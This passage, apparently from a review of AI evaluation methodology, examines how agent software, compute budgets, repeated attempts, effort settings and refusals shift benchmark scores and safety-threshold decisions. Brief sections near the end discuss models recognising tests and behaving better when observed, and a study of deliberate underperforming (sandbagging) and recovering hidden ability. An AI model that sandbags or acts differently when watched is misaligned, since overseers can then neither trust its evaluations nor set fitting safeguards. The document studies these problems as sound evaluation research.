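The evidence on prompting is thin. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on simulated customer-service tasks with four set-ups, using only 15 tasks for each combination of model and set-up. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 27 points, a difference of four tasks. Worked examples tripled the gap between two Claude models, but only from one task to three. The paper also cites a report that the official worked examples for the benchmark's airline tasks overlap with the test. Such examples could raise a score without revealing any skill that a user could rely on.

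Many more studies examine agent software, and their results conflict. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench. Scores for the same model with different software had a median range of 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points for the same software with different models. Teams chose which entries to submit, and repeat entries with the same model and software also differed, by a median of 5.4 points.

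In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a controlled comparison of five models with three kinds of agent software on general research questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 points depending on the software, after Starace excluded runs affected by a technical fault. GPT-5.5's score varied by only about 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their software, but the results didn't support this. One of the three programs came with different tools, so the design of the software may not account for the whole difference.

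Other researchers found much smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two commercial products with METR's own, simpler software. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. When METR resampled its data, Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's software in about half of the samples (50.7%), and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%.

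A difference in speed may explain part of the conflict. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a computer. Changing the software moved GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 20 points under the standard time limits, but most of the gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, so the better software had mainly helped the model finish in time. METR gave its models generous budgets, and quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code barely changed the result, so slow software would have lowered their scores less.

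Whether that 20-point gap matters depends on the user. Someone who needs an answer in ten minutes benefits from faster software, but someone who can leave the model running overnight may not. Token use can also vary widely when scores are similar. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that software changed pass rates by no more than 8 points, while tokens per solved task varied up to 40-fold.

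The effect of more computing depends heavily on the test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger computing budgets than testers usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
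| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra compute making little difference, since a budget 600 times as large added almost nothing.

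Hacking is at the other extreme. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the rise in time horizons over the past year looks about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Someone who always tested with 2.5 million tokens would get consistent scores, but those scores would increasingly understate what the newest models can do.

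### Do models keep their order?

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured whether different agent software puts models in the same order. With a very large number of tasks, their measure simplifies to

agreement between software = V ÷ (V + W)

V is the variance in the models' overall ability, and W is the variance in how well particular models suit particular software. If W is zero, the models rank in the same order with all software. If W is much larger than V, their order with one program is a poor predictor of their order with another.

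Across nine benchmarks, agreement ranged from 0.15 for web browsing to 0.85 for reproducing the results of scientific papers. Each benchmark had only two or three kinds of software, so the estimates are imprecise (for web browsing, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.58). Hardy and colleagues also show that adding even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because extra tasks do not reduce W.

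The same data ranked particular combinations of model and software with a reliability of 0.94 or higher. A leaderboard can therefore help buyers choose between products even when it is a poor measure of the model inside them.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It finds that new software changes models' scores but roughly preserves their ranking, and argues that software can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't help us compare models of similar capability or judge whether a model near a safety threshold has crossed it.

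### One success or sixteen in a row?

Models that score the same with one attempt per task can score differently with several. Suppose two models each score 50% with one attempt. One always solves the same half of the tasks, while the other has an even chance on every task. With four attempts per task, the first model solves 50% of the tasks at least once and the same 50% every time. The second solves 94% at least once but only 6% every time.

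The outcome determines which figure is informative. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so one success in four tries may be enough. A patient who gets four different answers about a symptom can't tell which is right, so consistency matters much more.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. This raised scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. People who ask a model such questions rarely have an answer key, so the score with feedback overstates what they would get. Even the 9-point gain is an overestimate, because it includes correct answers that a model later abandoned. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores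 on most of the tests, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. They asked each model every question six times and estimated its chance of getting all four variants in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

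The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Four of them appear here, with Claude Fable 5.2 for comparison:

| Model | One try, highest effort | Sixteen in a row, highest effort | Sixteen in a row, low effort | Average reasoning tokens, highest and low effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% | 204 and 14 |
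| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 9,852 and 787 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% | 382 and 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% | 6,616 and 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% | 2,951 and 125 |

GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try and 16 times in a row 92.4% of the time. If its mistakes were spread evenly at random, the second figure would be only 70%. It is higher because most of the mistakes are on a few questions that the model nearly always gets wrong. Users could, in principle, learn to avoid failures of that kind, which they couldn't do if the mistakes were random.

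Changing the effort setting also changes how the models rank. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Gemini 4 Neon by about 7 points at the highest effort but loses by about 12 at low effort. At low effort, it also scores below its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, though their margins of error overlap. Each company defines "low" for itself. At that setting, Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens and GPT-6.2 Astra used 14. Companies count tokens differently, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Testers who set every model to "low" may wrongly think they have held the method constant.

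Extra effort improves some skills more than others. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency from 55% to 98% on questions about maths and following rules, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. Two equal overall scores from different effort settings could therefore reflect different strengths.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use. Most of the models they tested came out later, but the questions still target known weaknesses.

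### The same model on both sides of a threshold

Developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and describes safeguards tailored to each. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

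An invented example shows what can go wrong. A developer tests models on 100 hacking tasks. It also stages exercises in which people use each model to attack a practice network, with up to 50 million tokens per task. People using a model called Reference barely succeed. Reference scores 40 on the test with 50 million tokens per task, so the developer requires strong safeguards for any model that scores 40 or more.

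| Model | Score with 2 million tokens | Score with 50 million tokens | Can attackers take over the network? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 20 | 40 | Yes, just |
| Persistent | 15 | 50 | Yes |
| Quick | 25 | 30 | No |

To save money, another team retests Reference with 2 million tokens per task. The model scores 20, well below the threshold, so the team removes the safeguards. The low score is false reassurance, because neither the model nor the attackers have changed.

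No threshold for the smaller budget would classify all three models correctly, because any threshold low enough to trigger safeguards for Persistent would also trigger them for Quick, which doesn't need them. For example, a threshold of 20 gives the right result for Reference, but Quick scores 25 and gets safeguards, while Persistent scores 15 and gets none, although it is more dangerous than Reference.

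The developer could use the short test if longer runs helped every model equally, or at least didn't change the models' ranking. AISI found that newer models gain more from longer runs, which suggests that this assumption is risky for hacking. It would be much safer for medical conversations, where extra tokens hardly changed the scores.

### Low scores without low ability

A model that refuses to answer gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 refused harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. It makes sense to count those refusals as failures, since a user would have got no help.

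In a test of dangerous skills, counting refusals as failures treats a safeguard as a lack of ability. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the remaining 60 correctly. Its score is 45, but without refusals it could be anything from 45 to 85. The score of 45 is the better guide to what users will achieve if they can't get around the refusals, but if they can, the developer needs to know what the model would score without refusing. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes one solution, which is to test versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse.

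A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model sometimes said it suspected it was being tested. The main concern there was whether the model behaved better when observed than it would elsewhere. Recognising a test could also raise or lower a capability score, since a model might put more or less effort into a test than into ordinary work.

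Failing to recognise a test can also distort a model's score. METR noticed that GPT-5, running in Codex, often ended by offering further help to a nonexistent user, and seemed not to realise that the test was fully automated. A model that expects a reply might stop before it has finished, and its score would then partly measure how well it had understood the situation.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that models can also underperform deliberately or have knowledge that training has suppressed, and that fine-tuning on a few correct examples can bring hidden ability back.

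Sometimes the test is faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit that found problems in 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, about a third of the total. After repairs, success rates on five of them rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the automatic checker had been rejecting valid solutions. The ranking of 19 combinations of model and software hardly changed, but some scores moved by up to 12 points, which could change whether they cross a fixed threshold.

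### The strongest attacker or the likely user?

Some testers argue for using the strongest elicitation available, so that the score estimates the most a skilled, well-funded person could get out of a model. That maximum is the main concern if a single success would be catastrophic. Others want to match the conditions of likely users, which better estimates how much help most people will get. The studies above don't show which kind of score better predicts uplift, because they compared scores under different methods without measuring what people achieved.

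OpenAI leans towards the strongest elicitation. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. *CT0* (2026), which describes an AI system for cybersecurity, calls maximum-effort scores "legitimate upper bounds for risk governance" but criticises reports that leave out the budget behind them. Both descriptions can be right, because a maximum-effort score may be far above what an ordinary user would get and still below what a more inventive tester will achieve later.

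Safety frameworks usually call for test conditions that match realistic attackers rather than average customers. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for fine-tuning, teams of agents and whichever tools make the model perform best, but ties the effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, testers similarly had to consider what realistic attackers could do, and to test models without safety training that might hide their abilities. The 2026 version replaced the section on capability assessment with one on risk reports.

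The two positions are therefore closer than they sound, and much of the disagreement is about which attackers to plan for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored Microsoft's approach at 75% on this point, partly because Microsoft didn't explain in its framework what resources it assumed attackers would have.

The distinction has nearly disappeared for computing budgets. AISI's hacking tests with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 per run on average, and none cost more than $60. In a separate study of attacks on practice networks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. A realistic test of hacking should therefore include long runs. Fine-tuning is different because outsiders can freely retrain a downloadable model but usually can't retrain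 one that a company keeps on its own servers. Telling a model which answers are correct is realistic only if attackers could find out themselves.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing across a range of budgets. Large budgets show what well-resourced groups could achieve, and small ones show how accessible misuse is to everyone else. This seems better than choosing one budget, because no single score can estimate both. Testing a range can also reveal which kinds of task benefit from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget raised success on a test of attacking computer systems but brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defending them. If that pattern holds more widely, comparing the two skills on a small budget would understate attackers' strength relative to defenders.
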